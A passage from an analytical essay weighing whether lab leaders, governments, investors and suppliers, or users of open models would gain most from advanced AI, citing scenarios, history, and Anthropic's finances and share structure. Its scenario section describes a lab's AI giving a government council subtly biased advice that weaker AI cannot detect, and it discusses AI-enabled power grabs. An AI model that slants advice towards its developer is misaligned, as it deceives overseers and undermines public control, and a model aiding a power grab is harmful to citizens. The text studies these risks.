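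The committee as a group, at most about twenty people, therefore holds the real power. Its members could use the AI to decide the 2028 election, but enough of them vote to keep it fair. *AI 2027* doesn't expect this arrangement to last. Either the members split and somebody alerts Congress or the press, which spreads control to the legislature and perhaps to the public, or the committee uses the AI to end democracy. The forecasters find both outcomes plausible.

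In the 80,000 Hours scenario, Apex AI has three of the council's nine seats, and its power becomes visible when the president proposes to block its merger with another lab, Paradox AI. The merged company would have 60% of the compute used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that China will overtake the United States and that the economy will collapse, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. Those models run on Apex's technology and are slightly biased towards its interests, but less advanced AI can't detect the bias. By 2035 in the scenario, Apex's executives could openly seize the council but don't need to.

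The officials have more formal power in this second story, since Apex has only a third of the seats, but they do worse in practice because they can't check the advice they get. The number of seats a government holds matters less than whether it has its own people and AI systems to test what the lab supplies.

### Atomic energy and the East India Company

History has examples both of a state that kept a decisive technology for itself and of a company that acquired the powers of a state.

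The first precedent is atomic energy in the United States. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that produced it. Companies could not own nuclear reactors until Congress relaxed the law in 1954. Aschenbrenner expects AI to follow the same path, with the government keeping military uses for itself and opening civilian ones to business once the danger has passed. He notes that private companies still make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

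The atomic bomb is a good comparison for governments' motive to take control of advanced AI. Once officials understood what the bomb could do, they did not leave it in private hands. The bomb project also shows that a state can own a technology without doing all the work, since industrial contractors ran many of the plants.

Government control of AI would start from very different conditions than government control of the atomic bomb did. The US government had paid for the bomb project and already owned it, so in 1946 it had no powerful private owners to take it from and no mass market to disrupt. AI labs have investors, hundreds of millions of users and direct access to the president. Uranium is also much easier to guard than a file of model weights, and even so, the American monopoly on the bomb lasted only until the Soviet test of 1949.

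The atomic case also supports the worry about who inside the state would gain power. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. Although nuclear weapons are publicly owned, a US president can still order their use without anyone else's approval.

The East India Company, an English trading company founded in 1600, is a warning about what happens when a state acts late. Gautam Mukunda compared it to AI labs in a 2026 Bloomberg column. The Company minted coins, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and it raised them during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s almost a quarter of British MPs owned its shares or took its money.

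The Company's history is the best answer to Amodei's point that companies lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. The Company built the infrastructure, and ruled for about a century without much legitimacy. The British state did eventually take control, after decades of soft nationalisation. Parliament first regulated the Company in 1773, put its political decisions under a board of ministers in 1784, and ended its remaining trade monopoly in 1833. The Crown took over its lands and army only in 1858, after the Indian uprising of 1857.

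The US government would be in a much better position to control the main American labs than Parliament was to control the East India Company. The labs are inside the country, while the Company's army was in India, months away by ship, and never threatened London. But Parliament had 85 years to go from first regulating the Company to taking it over. If AI research speeds up as much as some forecasters expect, a government might have months.

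The takeover did very little for the people the Company had ruled. British officials replaced British directors, but Indians still had no vote on who governed them. Shareholders kept receiving dividends from Indian revenues until the 1870s.

### Whether a state could do it, and whether it should

One doubt about this view is that a government would need the people it was taking over from. It can seize weights and servers, but researchers can resign, and few officials know how to train a frontier model. The government also depends on suppliers. According to the Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud business alerted officials to the problem with Fable 5, so the government was relying on one company to tell it about another. The usual reply is that the state can hire contractors, as it did for the atomic bomb. Automated research would also make the researchers easier to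 replace, whoever was in charge. This answers the doubt about staff, but the government would still rely on AI that the lab built, which is how Apex kept its hold on the council.

Another doubt is whether governments can act quickly enough. The Manhattan Project started slowly. President Roosevelt received Einstein's warning in 1939, yet the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his research, after months of waiting. In 1941 the American committee in charge spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable, and the full effort began only that December. If a lab could make three years' progress in four months, a two-year delay would end the government's chance of taking control. Herd replies that informal monitoring can start early and grow as the stakes become clearer. The Fannie Mae case supports this, because the regulators already knew the companies and had a law ready.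 A government that first hears of a breakthrough when it is complete may have no chance to prepare in this way, which makes measures such as incident reports and resident inspectors more important than they look.

R Street objects instead that the state may be the greater danger. It argues that government ownership would reward firms for pleasing politicians, protect established companies from competition, and give officials a way to shape what AI tells people. For the last point, it cites the federal broadcasting regulator, whose chairman has threatened stations' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. Even if R Street is right that governments shouldn't take control, that doesn't make them less likely to. If anything, the Illinois steel plant suggests that politicians use such powers once they have them.

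Others fear private control more. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs cannot be left in charge of it. Herd sees merit on both sides, because fewer projects would mean fewer chances for accidents or malicious use, but government control could give great power to dangerous people and make the race with China more hostile.

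Some of the danger depends on how a government project is built. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a specialised internal audit and planning in advance how to respond to a power grab from within. Davidson and colleagues would prefer that governments avoid a single project unless they need one to reduce other risks. They also want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, and they want no one person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. A president who wanted that power would have reason to resist such rules, so the rules would have to be in force before the AI is in use.

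## The view that investors and suppliers of computing power gain most

Lab leaders and governments would compete to direct the AI, but a third view holds that most of the income from it will go to the owners of shares, chips and data centres. These owners could gain without a coup or an emergency law, because they would only have to keep what they already own while other people's work became less valuable.

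### Why income would move from wages to capital

The *labour share* is the fraction of a country's income that people, including the self-employed, earn by working. The rest goes to the owners of companies, machines, buildings and land. In the United States the labour share is about 55%, and employees' pay and benefits alone come to about half of national income.

Workers have kept such a large share because most machines need people. A second lorry is useless without a second driver, so a haulage company that buys more lorries has to compete for drivers, which raises their pay. Self-driving lorries have the opposite effect, because if software can do an hour of driving for $4, no company has much reason to pay a person $25 for it. If AI could do almost every job, the cost of running it would limit almost every wage. That limit might be high while chips were scarce, but it would fall as they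 got cheaper.

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel develop this argument in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless governments redistribute it. They think this was wrong historically, because returns on capital fell when it grew faster than the supply of workers, but that it would hold once capital can replace workers. Returns would then no longer fall for lack of workers, and the families that started rich and saved the most would own a growing share of wealth.

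A made-up country shows the size of the effect. Suppose its richest tenth receives 30% of all wages and 80% of all income from capital. With a labour share of 55%, that group's share of national income is:

0.55 × 30% + 0.45 × 80% = 52.5%

If the labour share falls to 10%, it becomes:

0.10 × 30% + 0.90 × 80% = 75%

Everyone else's share drops from 47.5% to 25%. But if AI also tripled the country's output, their income would still rise by more than half. The argument therefore implies a more unequal economy, but not necessarily a poorer majority. The assumption about capital is plausible, since the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all household-owned stock, according to Federal Reserve figures.

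Trammell and Patel add that much of the new wealth is in private companies, where ordinary savers cannot invest. Anthropic's backers, for example, valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025. The public could first buy its shares on 19 November 2026, when its market value was about $2 trillion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Only earlier investors and staff had the chance to make thirty times their money.

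Rudolf Laine's essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* (2024) focuses more on what money can buy. Today a rich person who wants a great company or a scientific discovery has to find people who can produce it, but talent is hard to recognise, and talented people may not want the job. With AI, money could buy the result directly. Laine imagines venture capital funds running hundreds of start-ups staffed by AI, with no human founders. People who began with nothing would then have far fewer ways to become rich or influential, and the distribution of wealth at the time AI arrived could become permanent.

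Both essays drew objections. In *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel that people will keep valuing things made by other people. That would slow the fall in the labour share, although performers and carers can earn only what their customers have to spend. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025), Beren Millidge doubts that owning capital would protect even the owners. Once AI manages everything, he argues, owners would resemble the landed aristocrats who kept their titles while industrialists overtook them.

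### Why the labs may not keep the profit

Even if income moves to capital, it may not go to the owners of AI labs. Suppose Larkfield, the invented lab, sells a law firm an AI service that is worth $10 to the firm and costs $3 in chips and electricity to provide. If no other lab can match the service, Larkfield can charge almost $10 and keep nearly $7.

If two rivals catch up, the three labs undercut one another until none makes much profit, and the $7 goes to others. If chips are scarce, the labs bid against each other for computing power until it costs them almost $10, and the chip makers and data-centre owners collect the difference. If chips are plentiful, the price of the service falls towards $3 and the law firm gains, at least until its competitors force it to pass the saving on to clients.

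Anthropic faced both kinds of pressure in the third quarter of 2026. Price cuts on new models and discounts to customers reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It had to rent more at short notice, at a much higher price.

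### Who received Anthropic's money

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in that quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million, which puts its operating costs at about $17.5 billion. (Rounding the revenue up to $17 billion gives the slightly higher figure of $17.6 billion.) The published figures allow a rough breakdown:

| Cost | Amount | Share of costs | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure | About $10 billion | 57% | Cloud companies, data-centre owners and chip makers |
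| Matching staff donations | $1.96 billion | 11% | Charities, in a non-cash form |
| Pay in shares | $1.07 billion | 6% | Staff |
| Everything else | About $4.5 billion | 26% | Staff paid in cash, and all other suppliers |

The compute figure comes from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026), and the figures for share pay and donations come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The last row is the total minus these figures. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company as saying that $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments was one of the main causes of the loss.

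Anthropic therefore spent about 59 cents on compute for every dollar customers paid it. The quarter was not unusual. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts compute and infrastructure at $18.8 billion of the $34.5 billion Anthropic spent over the first nine months of the year.

A supplier's revenue overstates its gain, because data centres are expensive to build and run. Chip makers have still done very well. In the three months to October 2025, Nvidia reported a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57 billion, a net margin of 56%. Anthropic's operating margin a year later was 15% excluding share pay and the donation charge, and slightly below zero including them.

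Anthropic's investors do not appear in the table because their gains came from the company's rising value. Nolan explains that this rise also led to most of Anthropic's $23.3 billion net loss in the quarter, through an accounting charge on its convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a loss. The increase is a gain for Amazon, which holds such notes. These gains depend on what buyers expect the company to earn, and could disappear if those expectations change.

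### The bargaining position of chip and data-centre firms

Anthropic has also committed itself to paying suppliers about $895 billion in the coming years, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. Hindustan Times names the largest recipients:

| Supplier | Commitment | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Shareholder |
| Google | About $121 billion | Shareholder, and a rival developer of frontier models |
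| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Its AI unit is a rival developer |
| Amazon | About $110 billion | Shareholder |

These four account for more than half of the total. The $895 billion leaves out $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic plans to spend on Google's chips, and over $20 billion with the chip maker AMD, because those deals have no fixed dollar amount.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would be about $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal roughly thirteen years of revenue. They run until 2045, but CNN Chile reports that half the money, $447.5 billion, is due before the end of 2030, and $69.8 billion is due within twelve months of September 2026. That first-year amount is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate.

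Anthropic can afford that first year. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised over $107 billion more in November, through its initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) and a private sale alongside it. After that year, it will need either much higher revenue or more money from investors. The suppliers depend less directly on AI being profitable, because they have a contract for a fixed sum and lose only if Anthropic can't pay or they have to renegotiate.

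The third quarter suggests that labs accept such terms because a lab that books too little compute has to turn customers away or rent at the last minute. A lab also needs compute to train its next model. Suppliers are in a strong position when every lab is in a hurry and only a few firms can supply the compute.

Anthropic can push back to some extent because it manages chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as one pool and can move work to whichever suits it best. It is also building dedicated infrastructure of its own, which should replace the expensive short-term rentals. But these measures mostly help it play suppliers off against each other. All four chip designers depend heavily on the manufacturer TSMC, so switching between them moves bargaining power further up the supply chain without removing the bottleneck.

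Suppliers depend on the labs too. A data centre built for a lab that goes bankrupt could stand half empty, and a company with $121 billion of orders from one customer has a strong interest in keeping that customer in business. This may be partly why suppliers buy shares in labs. In Anthropic's private share sale, seven companies that sell chips or computing services (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC) bought $26 billion of stock. Some of that money will come back to them as payment for compute, and they will own part of the lab if it succeeds.

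Scarcity may not last, however. High profits attract new chip makers, and better software gets more work out of each chip. If supply caught up with demand, the suppliers' margins would shrink as the labs' margins have. If one lab's product became much better than its rivals', that lab could bargain with suppliers from a stronger position. The evidence from 2026 comes from a market with several close rivals and too few chips, so it is a poor guide to what would happen under other conditions.

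### Who owns the labs and who appoints the directors

A share normally gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote on who sits on the board. Anthropic has separated the two almost completely. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, staff and other investors | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
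| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
| E | Staff other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

Amazon owns 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake would rise to 23.8% if it converted all its notes into shares. Both companies hold Class N stock, so neither can vote. Amazon's 14.7% of the company makes up 33.9% of Class N, which means about 43% of Anthropic's shares carry no ordinary vote.

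The seven founders together own about 10%, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund has about 5%. The rest of the staff own shares and options, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. There are 1.77 billion options outstanding, and the founders hold fewer than 1% of them. At the offer price of $83, shares bought with these options would be worth about $147 billion before subtracting what the holders must pay for them. So the staff's options alone could be worth almost as much as the founders' stake, though they bring far less control. (These percentages don't all count options and notes in the same way, so they can't be added up exactly.)

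The founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share. Four founders who own perhaps 6% of the company can therefore outvote all other shareholders on general matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, notes that they would keep this power even if they gave away 98% of their shares. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders. The Class F share lapses if the number of founders in the arrangement stays below three for 90 days.

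This power was added late. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares seven drafts of the prospectus and finds that the first had no founder share and left control with the Trust.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of them vacant, and its members have no financial interest in Anthropic. Its job is to help the company balance profit against its stated purpose of developing AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national-security think tank. They can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but they can elect directors who will. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the trustees choose their own successors and that the Trust's governing agreement is not public.

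It is therefore hard to judge how secure the Trust's power is. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. If he is right, the staff's limited votes could matter in a serious dispute, but only if the staff sided with the founders. He also expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

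At OpenAI, a non-profit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the business and can remove them. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it reported that the Foundation held about 26% of the business, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors the remaining 47%. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank agreed in early 2026 to invest another $110 billion, which reduces the earlier holders' percentages. Unlike Anthropic's Trust, the Foundation has a large claim on the profits, which it is supposed to spend on charitable work. But the boards of the Foundation and the business have largely the same members, so the Foundation is a less independent check than its legal powers suggest.

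At both companies, the largest outside investors have a claim on enormous profits but little or no say over who runs the lab. Buyers of Anthropic's Class A shares can vote, but the prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

### What a share is worth when power is in dispute

A shareholder's claim on profits is a legal right, so its value depends on courts enforcing it. In autumn 2026 the founders of the internet company Cloudflare were defending a plan to strengthen their voting control in a Delaware court, and a similar plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta was challenged in the same court, according to The Legal 500. Investors can ordinarily at least challenge the people who run a company, but they would have much less protection against a lab leader who had stopped obeying courts or a government that changed the rules.

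The 2008 takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows how a state can take companies' profits while leaving investors their shares. In 2012 the US Treasury changed the terms of its rescue so that it received nearly all the companies' future profits. Shareholders sued, and in 2021 the Supreme Court rejected most of their case. The British government also decided how much the East India Company's shareholders would keep, but it let them keep their dividends.

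Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection in *Dos Capital* (2026), a reply to Trammell and Patel. Their argument assumes that when AI does all the work, everyone will still respect the property rights that humans established beforehand. He thinks that is unlikely to last. The objection is strongest for the far future that Trammell and Patel describe, in which families live off their capital for generations. It is weaker for the next few years, when labs will still need investors' money and suppliers' chips, and so will have good reason to honour their contracts with both.

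Owning a share also doesn't let anyone direct a model. A lab doesn't have to pay dividends, and Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to weigh the public interest against shareholders' returns. A lab's leaders could spend all its income on training better models, or use those models for their own projects, without breaking any promise to investors.

Wealth can still buy influence in other ways. 80,000 Hours warns that a small group could become rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and that governments that no longer depended on their citizens' work would have less reason to serve them. That danger exists whether the money comes from a lab, a chip maker or a cloud company.

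Suppliers' control of servers also gives them more direct power than their shares do. Amazon has no vote at Anthropic, but it runs many of the servers on which Anthropic's models depend, and it could do great damage by refusing to renew a contract. Refusing would put at risk about $110 billion of orders and Amazon's stake, which is worth more than $150 billion at the offer price.

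## The view that rival firms and ordinary users will share the technology

Lab leaders, governments and investors can gain the most if the best model, the authority to command it, or the chips to run it on stay scarce. A fourth view is that the best model won't stay scarce for long. Rivals will copy new methods, free models will follow paid ones, and competition will lower prices until most of the value goes to the people and firms that use AI. No lab leader would then have exclusive access for long, and a government could not keep the technology to itself by taking over one company.

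### How a discovery leaves the lab

Apart from theft, a lab's discoveries can reach its competitors through publication, hiring, distillation and downloadable weights.

Publication is the oldest way that AI technology spreads between developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. Many organisations share their complete code, data and training methods, and a leading lab can't prevent this by withholding its own work.

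Hiring is harder to block. The law forbids an engineer to take secret files to a new employer, but she will still remember which approaches worked. Knowing which ones failed also helps, because the first lab may have used a great deal of compute on each failure. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, generally refuses to enforce contracts that bar staff from joining a competitor.

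*Distillation* means training one model on another's outputs. A rival sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to give similar answers. The rival can then skip much of the trial and error that went into the strong model without ever seeing its weights. Labs try to forbid this, with limited success. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI. They write that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. They also allege that American data-labelling companies sell training data to Chinese developers, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* (2026).

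Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the finished model, not just the method for building it. This sharing can continue as long as at least one developer near the frontier has a reason to give its models away. Several Chinese developers have such a reason, because their government wants an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. The chairmen add that these companies are making heavy losses, which state investment funds and subsidised compute help to cover.

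### Chinese models in American companies

The chairmen found that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. Their investigation looked closely at three companies. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Airbnb built a customer service agent on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that Airbnb's chief executive called "fast and cheap". Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, based its own model on Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI in Beijing. The delivery company DoorDash has approved and deployed several families of Chinese models.

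Three companies are too few to show how common the practice is, and Airbnb says it still relies overwhelmingly on American models. A better indication of scale comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes each request to whichever model the customer chooses. AI companies bill by the *token*, a fragment of a word. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models in August 2026, and that most of those models were Chinese. The service probably attracts developers who like to switch models, so the national share may be lower. But OpenRouter's figures don't include models that companies download and run on their own machines.

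Open-weight models can process most of the tokens and still receive a small share of the spending. According to the chairmen, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. Suppose the difference is only tenfold, and open-weight models process 60 of every 100 tokens while American ones process the other 40. The open-weight models would receive 60 ÷ (60 + 400), or 13%, of the spending.

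Paid services are still concentrated. In September 2026, 43.8% of businesses paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to figures from the payments company Ramp cited by the newsletter Big Technology. Only 55.9% paid for any AI, so at least half of the paying businesses must have paid both labs. This is good evidence that customers can move between labs, but it doesn't show that they have many labs to choose from.

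An American company that downloads Qwen gets some control over the model as well as a cheap service. It can retrain the model on its own data and keep running it even if Alibaba objects. Airbnb told the investigators that open-weight models gave it "full flexibility", while proprietary ones offered little. The chairmen reply that such a company also takes on the priorities and assumptions that the developer trained into the model. Uren finds their account of the security risks vague and points out that DoorDash already treats all output from these models as untrusted.

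Nobody can recall open model weights that people have already downloaded, but developers can withhold new versions. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. American policy could also reduce adoption, since the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A Brookings Institution researcher explains in Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* (2026) that a general ban would be difficult, because the models are freely available online and a ban might violate the First Amendment's protection of speech.

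Big labs can buy the companies that use open models to compete with them. Cursor was an independent company competing this way until August 2026, when SpaceX, which develops its own frontier models, bought it at a valuation of $60 billion. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026) reports that Cursor has since told the committees it may phase out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk.

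### Many users, few developers

Few companies can develop frontier models, even if many others can use them. In October 2024, *Distinguishing ways AI can be concentrated* judged that AI development was becoming concentrated and that the companies providing AI as a service were consolidating, but that control over what AI does was more widely spread. Such control could range from every important AI system obeying the US president to billions of people directing AI for their own purposes.

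A deal that Microsoft was reportedly negotiating in November 2026 shows how a developer can lose control over who gets its models. OpenAI bars most Chinese firms from using its AI. But Microsoft has the right to sell OpenAI's technology without those restrictions, and it was close to a $500 million agreement to supply ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026).

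Narayanan and Kapoor explain why control might stay spread out even as AI improves. They compare AI to electricity and separate its spread into four stages: inventing a method, building products with it, people deciding to use those products, and firms and laws slowly reorganising around them. Each stage can move only so fast. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, and the gains came when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. By this reasoning, a lab with a much better model would still need banks, hospitals and factories to work out what to do with it, and they would keep much of the control over how they used it.

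Narayanan and Kapoor list five groups that can control AI: governments, model developers, application developers, the organisations that deploy AI, and end users. They want control to be as close to end users as possible, but they don't think this will happen automatically. They count inequality and the concentration of power among the serious risks of ordinary AI, and argue that policies to limit who can have powerful models would make both worse by reducing competition.

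Their position on self-improving AI has shifted. In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that their argument would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the technology. Narayanan was more cautious in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), writing that the framework is correct unless a sharp break occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI. Commenting separately on Anthropic's figures for automated work, he argued that people can stay in control as long as they do the hard-to-specify work between tasks. He thought they could lose that control if AI research ran as a fully closed loop.

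Narayanan's exception narrows his disagreement with those who expect lab leaders to win, since their argument starts from such a loop. AI agents already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, so the exception is no longer a remote possibility. But leading a task is much less than running the whole process, and Narayanan points out that nothing at Anthropic had yet reached the highest level on the company's own automation scale.

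Slow adoption also protects people only from power gained through the economy. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to reorganise. A lab leader who used AI to hack a rival or design weapons wouldn't have to wait either. Protection against such uses of AI has to come from good defences and from other people having AI that is nearly as capable.

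### How much of the value users keep

If AI does spread, we can measure its users' gain as *consumer surplus*, the difference between the most they would pay for it and what they actually pay.

Consider three possible customers of Larkfield, the invented lab. A translator would pay up to $60 a month for its model, a shopkeeper $40 and a student $15. Serving each of them costs $5. If nobody else sells a comparable model and Larkfield has to charge everyone the same price, its most profitable choice is $40. If rivals catch up and the price falls to $6, the result is very different:

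| Monthly gain | Larkfield alone, price $40 | Several rivals, price $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | $20 | $54 |
| Shopkeeper | $0 | $34 |
| Student | $0 (doesn't buy) | $9 |
| Labs' profit | $70 | $3 |
| Total | $90 | $100 |

Competition raises the total by only $10, which comes from the student who can now afford the service. But it raises the users' share from 22% to 97%.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the US nonfarm business sector captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* The rest went to others, mostly consumers. He based this figure on estimates that innovators initially keep about 7% of the value and that their extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year.

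A simple version of the calculation shows how 7% becomes 2.2%. Suppose an innovation is worth $100 a year to society forever. The innovator keeps $7 of that in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 by the tenth. Discounted at 9% a year, the innovator's income is worth about $26 today and the whole innovation about $1,211, so the innovator's share is 2.2%.

Econlib (2004) found the general result unsurprising, since corporate profits are only 10% to 15% of national output and much of that is an ordinary return on buildings and equipment. But it doubted that the exact figure should be treated as settled. The bigger problem with applying the result to AI is that the innovators' share is low partly because competitors caught up with them, so the estimate can't show that competitors will catch up this time. If the profits in the example never shrank, the innovator would keep the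 full 7%, and a monopolist that could charge each customer the most they would pay would keep far more. Even a small share could be an enormous sum. If AI created $10 trillion of value, 2.2% of it would be $220 billion.

Evidence from AI has so far fitted Nordhaus's pattern. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model that scored about as well as GPT-3.5 on a broad multiple-choice exam fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. That level of performance was outdated by then, however, and customers usually want something better. Big Technology reports that companies are struggling with rising AI bills, and that 51% of chief information officers in a Gartner survey expected AI to increase the total cost of their technology.

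The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They asked people to choose between keeping these tools for a month and giving them up for various sums. The average user wanted about $98, and the economists multiplied this by 12 months and some 82 million users. People often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so the true value may be lower. It would still have been large compared with the companies' revenue of about $7 billion.

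Consumer surplus isn't income, though, so the translator can't use her $54 to buy shares or hire a lobbyist. If her customers start using the same cheap model instead of hiring her, she could be worse off overall.

Competition may weaken as well. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack* (2026), think the labs will escape the price war over models by selling complete products that become deeply embedded in customers' businesses and are hard to replace. A bank that has rebuilt its lending department around one lab's agents can't switch as easily as a developer on OpenRouter. Many businesses now pay two labs, which suggests that this lock-in is still at an early stage.

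### Models that labs hold back

Ordinary users can't share in a model that its developer doesn't release. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

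Holding a model back also removes some of the ways rivals catch up. A competitor can't distil a model it can't query, except through someone who has access, and the lab won't publish the methods or the weights. Rivals can still hire the lab's staff, but hiring will matter less if AI does most of the research and few people know how the latest model works. The argument that the technology will be widely shared is therefore weakest during a period of fast, secret, automated research, which is also when lab leaders seem most likely to gain power.

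Events in 2026 suggest that withholding a model keeps its abilities from others for only a limited time. In June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In September an American frontier developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattacks by itself at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee says that anyone can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Kapoor and Narayanan had written in May that restricting access might help briefly but was not a "silver bullet" while open-weight models were only months behind. Zhipu may have been further behind in abilities other than hacking, however.

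Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, objects to treating restricted access as inevitable. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a few companies' approval to work with the best AI. He describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade its model's answers to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski complains that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

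Konwinski compares AI to the early internet. Telecommunications and computing companies had every incentive to make the internet a closed system, but it stayed open because individuals such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed it so that anyone could build on it. Konwinski wants governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for a shared research centre with frontier-scale compute. The House chairmen propose a national open-weight programme that would include public computing power and lawful access to American frontier models for training.

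Konwinski is right that restricting access is a choice, but the comparison with the web understates the cost of the alternative. A student could build a website on a cheap computer, while Konwinski himself puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions and doesn't expect a shared centre to match the largest labs' budgets. Whoever provided the money and chips might want influence in return. Some supporters of openness already have commercial motives. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none of them is strong enough to develop its own chips.

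### The hardware behind a free model

A free model can still need expensive equipment. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte each, they fill 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a single copy takes at least 18 of them, and few households own comparable equipment.

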